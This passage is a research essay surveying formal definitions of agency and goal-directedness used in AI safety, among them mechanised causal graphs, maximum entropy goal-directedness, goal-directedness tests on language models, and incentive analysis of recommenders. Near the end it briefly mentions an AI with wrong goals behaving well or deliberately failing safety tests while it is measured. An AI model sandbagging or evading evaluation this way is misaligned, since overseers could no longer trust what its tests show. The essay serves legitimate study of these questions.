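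Three of the people who wrote *Discovering Agents* later took the generous view in work with two others (MacDermott and colleagues). They use Dennett's ranking of agents by how they adapt, which runs from evolution at the bottom, through experience and planning, to learning from others at the top. They think language models probably belong at the top, because the models learn a great deal from humans during training and people can teach them more in the prompt.

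How much a model can learn without new weights is partly an empirical question. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents worked through streams of related tasks and learned only from their own attempts and the environment's feedback. With the best method of keeping this experience in the context, the text that the model reads before it acts, mean success rose from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent. Updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6 per cent, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came without changing them. The experiment measured how well agents reuse what they know about an environment, not whether they respond when their actions begin to have new effects.

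Bandit algorithms pass the adaptation test, although a bandit program's code is as fixed as a frozen network's weights and only its record of past rewards changes. An LLM agent can keep a similar record in its context. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) includes bandit problems among the tasks such agents face, and notes that an agent's actions help determine the context it learns from next. If a fixed program with a changing record is an agent, it is hard to see why a frozen model with a changing context couldn't be one.

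The mouse on the ice can make the disagreement exact. Suppose the mouse no longer learns, but a machine beside the ice prints a notice giving the current values of the slip parameter *p* and the cheese parameter *q*. Training has taught the mouse the best choice for every notice, and it goes right whenever the two choices are equally good. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss such a mouse, but their tests give it two verdicts:

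- If the model includes the notice, the mouse's decision rule is a fixed table from notices to choices. Changing *p* or *q* changes the notice but not the table, so the procedure finds no agent.
- If the model leaves the notice out, the decision rule is just the probability of going right, and it responds to *p* and *q* as a learning mouse's would. It stops responding to *q* when *p* is 0.5, so the arrow from *q* is terminal and the procedure finds an agent.

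A less capable mouse might read the notice about the cheese but ignore the one about the ice. It would keep choosing the side with the cheese even when its choice had no effect on where it ended up, so it fails the second disconnection test and isn't an agent in either model.

Some language models may resemble this less capable mouse. Ward notes that they may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt, so he ties agency to adapting robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The disconnection tests suggest a way to check a released model for robust adaptation without retraining it. An evaluator could tell the model that an action now has different consequences and see whether its choice changes, then tell it that its choice no longer affects anything and see whether it still reacts to further changes. However, a model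 that didn't believe the messages would be difficult to distinguish from one that couldn't adapt.

Ward also regards robust adaptation as essentially equivalent to a second condition, that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. But these conditions are close to Ben's and Ana's tests, and only one of those tests counted the thermostat as an agent.

A more recent definition assumes that agents adapt. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), on whether training can make an AI system report what it knows, defines an agent as a map from each change in the environment to a policy. A single frozen policy is what the agent produces for one environment. Applying this definition to a language model still requires deciding whether a message about a change is an input to the model's one policy or makes the model switch to another.

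### What the modeller leaves out

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer in such cases depends on the chosen frame of reference. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input is fixed in one frame but adaptive in another, where any change in its output counts as adaptation. They make similar arguments about where a system's boundary lies, whether it is the source of its own actions, and whether it is pursuing a goal in a meaningful sense. Every system can be described as having some goal (a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill), so an observer needs a further principle to say which goals are meaningful.

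On the source of actions, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about the thermometer and its blueprint. If a utility variable is missing, the procedure labels its parents, the variables with arrows into it, as utilities. If a decision variable is missing, it labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. In the mouse example, leaving out the cheese makes the mouse's position the utility, so the mouse seems to like being on the right for its own sake. When somebody moves the cheese, the mouse starts going left, and the modeller has to conclude that its tastes have changed. A modeller who had included the cheese would have expected the mouse to go left. Kenton and colleagues added to the abstract of the 2023 journal version that their method discovers agents given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

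The two papers share an author, Jonathan Richens, but differ over how much depends on the frame. Abel and colleagues claim that one plausible choice of variables can identify an agent where another shows that there is none. In the forum discussion, Kenton had instead guessed that merging variables into fewer, coarser ones would change the number of agents but not whether there were any, though he had no results on this. His paper is more cautious and says that coarse-graining may affect whether agents are discovered. Abel and colleagues don't work through an example, but the mouse with the notice seems to be one, since it counts as an agent only in the model without the notice.

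Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to pick variables that represent things they care about and that they clearly know how to measure and change. A model of a recommender that leaves out users' opinions is a bad model for finding out whether the recommender changes those opinions. MacDermott and colleagues imagine a Mr Jones whose only choice in the model is whether to turn on his sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to that model, though he may still be able to walk around his garden. Nobody would conclude that he had stopped being an agent. So a developer who wanted to exempt an AI system from testing because it wasn't an agent would need to show that the verdict holds for several reasonable choices of variables. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest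 that one could select frames for their predictive or explanatory power.

### A human and a robot counted as one agent

The procedure can also miscount agents even when the variables are well chosen. In an assistance game, it counts the human and the robot as one agent because they share a utility. Suppose a woman wants either tea or coffee, and only she knows which. She gestures, the robot sees the gesture and brings a drink, and both get a utility of 1 if it is the right one.

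Kenton and colleagues think the graph of mechanisms is correct here and the mistake comes at the end, when the procedure groups decisions by the utilities they share. The merged diagram would mislead a safety analyst, because the difficulty of the game lies in the robot having to work out what the human wants.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might distinguish one agent from two. It holds when no loop of arrows connects a single agent's decision rules. The woman's best gesture depends on how the robot interprets gestures, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she uses them, so their rules form a loop. If she fetched the drink herself, she would remember what she wanted and wouldn't need a gesture. A loop might therefore indicate two agents. But it could also mislead, since a forgetful person who leaves notes for herself has to invent a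 code and then interpret it, and a rule based on loops might count her as two agents. Kenton and colleagues leave a solution to future work.

### The recommender and its users' opinions

Safety researchers can use influence diagrams to work out a system's incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether an agent can influence its utility through a given variable. In a diagram with one agent, there can be such an incentive only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility.

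Everitt and colleagues applied this to systems that recommend content. Such systems may push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable and it is easier to find content they will click on. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. In their diagram, the system sees a model of the user's initial opinion and chooses what to recommend. The recommendation affects both the user's later opinion and the number of predicted clicks, but no path runs from the later opinion to the predicted clicks. They concluded that the system has no incentive to control users' opinions and judged the design safe.

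Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the designers obtained the model of the user, which the diagram doesn't show. Designers commonly fit such models to past clicks. Suppose the records show that people who saw angry posts became angrier and clicked on six of the next ten items, while people who saw calm posts clicked on four. A model fitted to these records predicts more clicks after an angry post, so the system recommends angry posts. If angry posts had put people off, the records might show three clicks in ten, and the system would recommend calm posts. Its policy therefore responds to how recommendations change opinions.

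The mechanised graph has an arrow from the mechanism of the later opinion to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another from that second mechanism to the system's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that the system may be influencing people in a goal-directed way, which undermines the conclusion that the design was safe.

They think that Everitt and colleagues probably had a different procedure in mind. The designers might, for example, estimate how often a user would click if the user's opinion stayed as it was at the start. The records of people becoming angrier would then make no difference to the predictions, and the additional arrow would disappear. Both systems have the same influence diagram, but only the system trained on past clicks learns to recommend whatever shifted opinions profitably before. (Tom Everitt is an author of both papers, so he was partly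 correcting himself.)

Whether the system trained on past clicks is "trying" to change opinions depends partly on what "trying" means. Its predicted clicks for a user are based only on how earlier users reacted, so they would be the same even if that user reacted to a post in an unusual way. But the two systems would recommend different posts, and a regulator who approved the design because of the diagram would have approved both.

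Kenton and colleagues recommend trusting this kind of incentive analysis only when no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. They think this will often be a reasonable assumption, but it fails for the recommender, where the mechanism of the predicted clicks depends on how users react. They suggest that future work extend the analysis to mechanisms that depend on one another. Until then, the conclusion about recommenders and several later papers that use the same analysis depend on a condition that an ordinary influence diagram doesn't show.

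### An actor, a critic and the reward

The other dispute concerns a common design in reinforcement learning called actor-critic. One part of the system, the critic, estimates the reward that each possible action would bring. Another part, the actor, chooses an action on the basis of these estimates. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single step, where the action *A* affects the state *S*, and the state determines the reward *R*. The critic produces a list *Q* with one estimate for each action. They give each part its own utility:

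- The actor's utility is *Y* = *Q*(*A*), the critic's estimate for the action that the actor chose.
- The critic's utility is *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when that estimate equals the actual reward.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had questioned in 2019 whether incentive analysis was reliable, because it gave a strange result for a seemingly reasonable diagram of this system. In the diagram, the critic is the only agent and the actor is part of its environment. The critic's estimates affect *W* through *Y*, but neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the estimates to *W*. The analysis therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. But reinforcement learning is supposed to produce systems that obtain reward, and Kenton and colleagues agree that, in any intuitive or practical sense, this system is trying to influence both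 the state and the reward.

They attribute this to an agent missing from the diagram. Suppose action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 2 brings nothing. A critic that estimates both correctly gives the list (1, 0), and the actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's list becomes (0, 1) and the actor switches to action 2. If the experimenter swaps the effects but holds the critic's list at (1, 0), the actor stays with action 1. The actor therefore responds to the state's mechanism only through the critic's rule. But it responds directly to changes in how *Y* depends on its action, and it does so for the sake of *Y* itself. The procedure therefore labels *A* as a decision and *Y* as its utility, and finds two agents, the actor and the critic.

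Neither the actor nor the critic seeks reward on its own. The critic does equally well by correctly predicting a reward of 0 or a reward of 1, since *W* is 0 in both cases, and the actor's goal depends only on the critic's estimate. Together, however, they choose whichever action brings more reward. An analyst who considered only the critic's goal would miss this, and might approve the system believing it had no incentive to change the world.

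The corrected diagram doesn't immediately give the right incentives, because Everitt and colleagues defined instrumental control incentives for a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call for a definition for several agents that would capture the actor and critic's joint influence on the state and the reward. They also offer a simpler diagram that keeps only some of the variables and represents the whole system as one agent. In that diagram, the existing analysis finds an incentive to control the state and the reward. They accept both this diagram and the one with two agents as accurate descriptions of the system, and reject only the one in which the critic is the sole agent and the actor is part of its environment.

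## What makes a variable a mechanism, and a measure that needs none

The analyses of the recommender and the actor-critic system started with variables already sorted into object-level variables and mechanisms. The sorting matters because, in Kenton and colleagues' procedure, a variable without a mechanism can't be a decision. But their definition takes the two groups as given and includes no method for finding them in an ant, a company or a chatbot.

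### Who sorts the variables

Ryan Carey's questions about the spinal reflex and the ant were part of this complaint. He wrote that once the variables are sorted, it is simple to find an agent by looking for a path from the utility's mechanism to the policy. With a physical system, one first has to know what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape it count as representing the effects of its actions. The policy must respond to such a representation because an action can't change the policy that produced it. For the ant, the representation might be a belief about the coming battle, and Carey asked how accurate that belief would have to be. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the clear definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

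Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division. He pointed to an appendix of the paper that derives the division from a repeated game, like the mouse's repeated trials, so that the modeller needs to know only the object-level variables.

Another reader objected that this assumes rules change slowly. A person can abandon a policy after a single event, and other people who know this will plan for it, so an event within a round can change a rule. The same reader thought Kenton and colleagues themselves had trouble separating mechanisms from object-level variables. Their diagram of the recommender puts the system's model of the user among the object-level variables, though it looks like a mechanism. They also correct an earlier paper for drawing a decision rule as an ordinary variable.

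This reader's main objection concerned mechanisms that nobody can set. If we see a rule only through the behaviour it governs, the modeller has made the rule up and could have made up a different one. The modeller can change only a belief about the rule. Beliefs about rules come from watching what happens, so the arrow should run from the object-level variable to the mechanism, not the other way. Kenton and colleagues partly concede this when they advise modellers that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on every variable, including mechanisms.

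The forum discussion has no point-by-point answer, but Everitt responded to a related complaint. He had called practical algorithms almost irrelevant to the work, and a reader noted that the paper keeps mentioning experiments on real systems. Everitt said he had put it slightly too strongly. He wrote that it matters that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this grounds our thinking even when nobody can run it in practice.

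That reply works better for some systems than others. An experimenter can roughen the ice, move the cheese and work out the mouse's rule from many trials, but cannot install a new rule in the mouse, which the full procedure requires in order to check whether anything else responds to that rule. A neural network is easier, because an engineer can copy, edit or replace its weights. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take advantage of this by treating each mechanism as the parameters of a function, which they consider more natural for AI agents whose strategies are neural networks. This clearly answers Carey's question about what counts as a policy, but it also implies that a language model with fixed weights never changes its policy, however much it adapts to a conversation.

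### The same mouse, drawn twice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, with *Discovering Agents*, gives the sharpest version of the objection. It describes a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, sees whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves one way or the other. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The model has three variables: the cheese's position *S*, the mouse's move *D*, and *T*, which records whether the mouse gets the cheese.

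MacDermott and colleagues point out that this has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice, except that nobody has labelled any variable a mechanism. A modeller could equally well draw it with mechanism variables. The procedure from *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in the version with mechanisms and none in the other, although they regard the two as essentially the same causal model. The mouse with the printed notice also gained or lost its agency when the model changed, but there the modeller had left something out, whereas the complaint here is only about labels.

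A defender could answer that the procedure requires a mechanised model, so the drawing without mechanisms isn't a proper input and the result "no agent" doesn't really apply to it. The labels also have meaning, because calling the cheese's position a mechanism implies that the mouse can learn about a change before it settles on a rule, which repeated trials could test.

But this mouse looks before every move. The cheese's position is an object-level variable because it changes from trial to trial, yet the mouse responds to it every time. Repeating the trials can't show whether the mouse adopts a new rule in each trial or follows one rule ("go where the cheese is") throughout, so someone has to decide. MacDermott and colleagues therefore wanted a definition for ordinary causal models, where the question doesn't come up.

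### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Their replacement is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like the method of Orseau, McGill and Legg, it builds on Dennett's intentional stance. A variable is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimises that function.

To test such a hypothesis, one has to know what behaviour it predicts. A mouse that wants cheese may still be bad at getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it always succeeds. For each level of average utility that is possible in the environment, their candidate is the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. They measure randomness by entropy, and maximising entropy is a standard way to avoid assuming anything beyond what one has specified.

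For example, a mouse could find the cheese 80 per cent of the time overall by finding it every time on the left and 60 per cent of the time on the right. Wanting cheese doesn't explain why the mouse would do better on the left. The most random policy with the same overall success rate finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time on each side, and that policy represents a mouse of that competence.

The next step is to find the candidate that best predicts the real system, and to subtract what pure guessing would have achieved:

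MEG = max E[log P(action | candidate) − log(1/*k*)],

where *k* is the number of available actions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum runs over the candidates. If the system makes several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best candidate does the same, so its average (natural) log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. The average for guessing is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best candidate predicts it perfectly, with a log-probability of 0, and the MEG is 0.69.

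MacDermott and colleagues interpret these numbers as amounts of evidence. If the 80 per cent mouse goes to the cheese in eight of ten trials, that record is about 6.9 times as probable under the best candidate as under coin-tossing. If the perfect mouse goes to it in all ten, the ratio is 1,024.

### Why the size of the utility must not matter

In a single decision, each candidate picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is a "rationality parameter". With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the candidate picks the best action more reliably. The candidate that best predicts the 80 per cent mouse has β = log 2.

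Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy framework already used policies of this form to work out which goals explain a system's behaviour. Putting the utility function straight into it, which amounts to fixing β at 1, makes the result depend on the scale of the utilities, and that scale is arbitrary. A mouse that values cheese at +2 and its absence at −2 has the same preferences as one that values them at +1 and −1. But the perfect mouse's average log-probability is −0.13 on the smaller scale and −0.018 on the larger one, so doubling the numbers makes it seem more goal-directed. For the 80 per cent mouse, doubling them lowers the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

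MEG avoids this because it is a maximum over all values of β. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the policy unchanged, so the score stays at 0.19. Otherwise, two evaluators who agreed about a system's behaviour and its supposed goal could report different scores because they had picked different units for utility.

MacDermott and colleagues also changed what a utility is. In *Discovering Agents*, the utility is one of the variables already in the model. For MEG, it is a hypothesis about the system's state of mind, which the modeller adds to the model in order to test it. The modeller doesn't need a particular hypothesis. If they suspect a recommender of trying to influence users' preferences but can't say in which direction, they can search over every utility function that depends on those preferences and take the highest score. For the mouse, there are in effect only three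 such functions, since it can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or not care.

### Degrees, avoidance and instrumental goals

The adaptation definition gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG is 0 for random behaviour and increases with the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. For a single decision with *k* options, its maximum is log *k*. Larger problems give a system more opportunities to show its goal, so a mediocre player of a long game could easily score higher than a mouse that always makes the right choice. Scores from problems of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable.

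Under MEG, a system that reliably does the worst possible thing scores as high as one that reliably does the best. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 with respect to getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and a mouse is unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by accident. They accept that one might prefer a negative score, which they say could be produced by multiplying MEG by the sign of the difference from random performance, but they leave this out for simplicity. The sign does seem to matter for safety, since a user would want to know whether a system is pursuing a goal or working against it.

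MEG also blurs the difference between what a system wants for its own sake and what it wants as a means, which terminal arrows are meant to capture. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. The mouse on the ice affects whether it gets the cheese only through its position. If it always goes right, it scores 0.69 both for wanting the cheese and for wanting to be on the right.

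MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage here, because an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an evaluator can find evidence of a goal without tracing consequences arbitrarily far into the future. This is probably a good trade for an evaluator who only needs to know that a system is pursuing something, but it is a worse one for somebody who has to predict what the system will do when the usual means stop working.

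### The rock in the pipe gets full marks

MEG scores only what a system actually does in the circumstances it is in. Kenton and colleagues used the rock in the pipe to show why this isn't enough. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the rock, but their formula is easy to apply to it.

Suppose the rock's size is a decision with ten possible values, utility is higher the less water gets past, and exactly one size is best. The rock always has that size, so it follows the unique optimal policy, and the bound proved by MacDermott and colleagues gives it the maximum score, log 10, or 2.30. That is more than three times the perfect mouse's score. If five of the ten sizes blocked the pipe equally well, the rock's score would fall to log 10 − log 5 = 0.69, the same as the mouse's. With a hundred sizes and one best, it would be 4.61.

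MEG gives a system a score of 0 for goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. This doesn't exclude the rock, because its size affects the water. The modeller could instead say that the rock has only one possible size, in which case *k* is 1 and the score is log 1 = 0. So the score depends on whether sizes that the rock might have had count as options. With MEG, the modeller no longer has to decide what makes a variable a mechanism, but still has to decide what makes values count as alternatives, and for a rock this is no easier.

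Dennett's lectern has the same problem. If it could stay put or move in any of four directions, and we suppose that it wants to stay put, its MEG is log 5 = 1.61. Dennett excluded it because we can already predict it without the intentional stance, but MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with random guessing, which predicts a lectern very poorly. The device explanation of Orseau, McGill and Legg would predict it just as well as a goal would.

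Rocks and lecterns are harmless, but a trained policy can be just as unresponsive to its surroundings. Suppose a mouse goes right whatever it sees. If the cheese is always on the right, this mouse is optimal and scores 0.69 on the measure. If the cheese is always on the left, the mouse does as badly as possible and still scores 0.69. If the cheese is equally often on each side, the mouse finds it half the time and scores 0. A mouse that follows the cheese scores 0.69 in all three cases. An evaluator who tested both mice only with the cheese on the right couldn't tell them apart.

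MacDermott and colleagues call this weakness the main drawback of MEG. They warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, for instance if they differ only in their opening move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that calculating MEG under interventions on the environment, like those Kenton and colleagues use, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. The example of the mouse that always goes right suggests this could work, since mixing the two positions of the cheese was enough to bring the mouse's score down to 0.

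### Experiments on the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner and the goal is the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of carrying the program one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They calculated MEG both for this reward function and for the best utility function a small neural network could find.

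In one experiment, the program followed a good policy but took a random action some fraction of the time. With a tenth of its actions random, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the fitted utility function. With half random, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and by seven-tenths both were close to zero. This is the desired result, since a program that moves mostly at random isn't pursuing anything.

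In the other experiment, the program always followed an optimal policy, but the goal became easier as the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say that goal-directedness towards the true reward fell as the task became easier, because when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The scores roughly follow that pattern, although the last one goes up again. The fitted score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. It looks like the policy of a program whose only goal is to reach those squares, and few policies would do well at that narrower goal. So the method assigns the program a different goal from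 the one its designers gave it, and we can't tell from the program's behaviour which is right.

With one goal square, the fitted function scores lower than the true reward, though a search over utility functions ought to do at least as well. MacDermott and colleagues note elsewhere that their search can get stuck and gives only a lower bound. They call the experiments preliminary and warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments. It also requires running different policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough.

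The choice of variables still matters. Given enough utility functions, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because some function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little, they say. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if it is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

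### A stone that craves cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a grid with no cheese, they argue, every way of moving is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally. They conclude that the definition is too permissive. They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They concede that MEG is 0 in such cases, because the system can't affect its utility. But 0 is also the highest score anything could get there, so one might say that every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This seems a minor problem if MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants any.

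Their point about how finely to specify goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Perhaps it only wants to take the cheese now and eat it later. These are different utility functions, and some of them predict the same behaviour in every experiment anyone has run. In CliffWorld, for example, the wide goal and the narrow one both fit an optimal policy.

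They also object that MEG assumes a single agent in an otherwise random environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and one mouse may bluff by walking away from the cheese. The known methods for solving such games need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

Rajcic and Søgaard correctly conclude that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system, but Dennett could have accepted that. Once the variables and options are fixed, anyone who calculates the MEG correctly will get the same number, so the observer's choice lies in setting up the model. Abel and colleagues found the same dependence on a frame of reference in other definitions of agency.

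Rajcic and Søgaard see similar trouble for methods that look inside a system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the internal activity of models that had learned from either sparse or dense rewards, and took sparse rewards to correspond to goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that such a classifier still can't distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin.

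### Lack of effort and lack of ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time might not care very much, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier approaches, MEG among them, mix up these two explanations. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

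GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the system does as well as it can, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. Everitt and colleagues apply this score to language models, but it also works for the mice and the rock, with the same utilities of +1 and −1 for the mice.

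| System | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Mouse that goes to it 80% of the time and could always do so | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Mouse that goes to it 80% of the time and can do no better | 0.19 | 1 |
| Mouse that moves at random but could always go to the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse that always avoids the cheese but could always go to it | 0.69 | −1 |
| Rock with the best of ten sizes | 2.30 | 1 |

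The two measures disagree about the mouse that can do no better and about the one that avoids the cheese. But MEG can sometimes account for a lack of ability. If the model includes a smell that points the wrong way one time in five, and the mouse always follows the smell, then the mouse does as well as anyone could with that information, and its MEG is 0.69. This works when a modeller can represent the limitation as a variable outside the decision, but it is much harder when the limitation lies in the decision itself, as when a language model can't do the arithmetic.

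Everitt and colleagues measured ability separately by giving language models small tasks and then larger ones that combine them. In one large task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. In a smaller task, the model estimates the height of a single block. The researchers then simulated how well it would choose blocks if its errors were the same as in the small task, and compared this with the towers it actually built. In other tasks, models had to split blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build towers while the environment replaced some actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

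They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. None was fully goal-directed in every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall a little short when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its goal-directedness score was low.

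The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the measure captures something stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little but didn't close the gap.

The gap could have other causes. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, and that the models understand how the small tasks fit together. They mention that training may have taught models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, in which case a model that stops measuring could be pursuing a different goal effectively. They measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's responses, and all eight models they tested are now old. The results therefore support the distinction between effort and ability better than they support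 any claim about current systems.

Everitt co-authored all three definitions. The 2022 definition is about whether a system would adapt, the 2024 definition is about how well a goal predicts what the system does, and the 2025 definition is about how much of its ability the system uses. These are different properties, so a developer who reports that a model is "not very goal-directed" would need to say which one it lacks.

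### Looking for goals inside the system

A system can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such failures from a lack of goal-directedness. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B find its way, one step at a time, through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid visible as text. Its moves were less accurate with larger grids and with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on the layout of particular grids.

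Arghal and colleagues then put keys in the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards it. In grids with two equally short routes, it succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs when a useless key lay on one route and 75.5 per cent when neither route had one. They conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't fully suppress this. MEG would correctly register some directedness towards keys here, even though nobody had asked the model to pursue them.

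To find out what the model believed about a grid, they trained a separate small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, roughly locating the model and the goal but often missing walls. They then checked the model's moves against the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since a grid with few walls often has two good moves out of four. Changing the internal activity at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, so they haven't shown that the model uses this map.

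Another reason to look inside a system is that one with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because that serves its goals. Any measure that scores only behaviour will miss this if the system never behaves differently while being measured.

People who write rules for AI systems have begun to use more practical graded tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that bases its idea of intention on American case law and philosophy. Part of the protocol grades how well a system keeps a stable goal. A purely reactive system gets level 0, one that can restate its goal but is easily diverted gets level 1, and one that maintains its goal within a single context gets level 2. The levels serve as thresholds for managing risk, so a different definition of having a goal would change which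 systems face restrictions.

### Keeping the mechanisms after all

Jørgensen and colleagues returned to mechanism variables in 2026, partly to work out when a group of agents acts as a single agent. They define a mechanism variable as an agent with respect to a utility function if its response is rational for that function however the other mechanisms are set. They note that this definition is too easy to satisfy. If the utility is the same whatever happens, every response is rational, so everything is an agent. Describing a rock as an agent with such a utility makes no real predictions.

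They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock in the pipe isn't a non-trivial agent, because its size is the same however wide the pipe is. This rule is very close to the adaptation definition, and it needs the mechanism variables that MEG had removed.

Their definition still isn't equivalent to that of Kenton and colleagues. Consider a mouse, discussed in neither paper, that plays perfectly whenever its choice matters and habitually chooses the side with the cheese when the ice makes its choice irrelevant. The habit never makes the mouse do worse, so its response is rational in every setting, and Jørgensen and colleagues would count it as a non-trivial agent. But the mouse still responds to the cheese after the experimenter has disconnected its choice from the outcome, so the arrow from the cheese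 parameter isn't terminal and the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds no decision. Both definitions predict the same behaviour from this mouse, and whether we call it an agent wouldn't change how anyone guards the cheese, so the disagreement about it is verbal.

Kenton and colleagues guessed that merging variables wouldn't change whether a model contains any agents. Jørgensen and colleagues support half of this guess by proving that non-trivial agency can't emerge at a higher level of abstraction. They also give a formal reason for describing the actor and the critic as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues had only suggested. The diagram with one agent is a valid abstraction of the diagram with two, meaning that the simpler model faithfully captures the more detailed one.

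## Power defined as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position in the world as how much a perfectly competent agent could achieve from there, whereas the definitions of an agent all concern how a system relates to its goals. They developed this definition to find out whether people who fear that advanced AI will seek power are only projecting human ambitions onto machines.

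### Taking human nature out of the question

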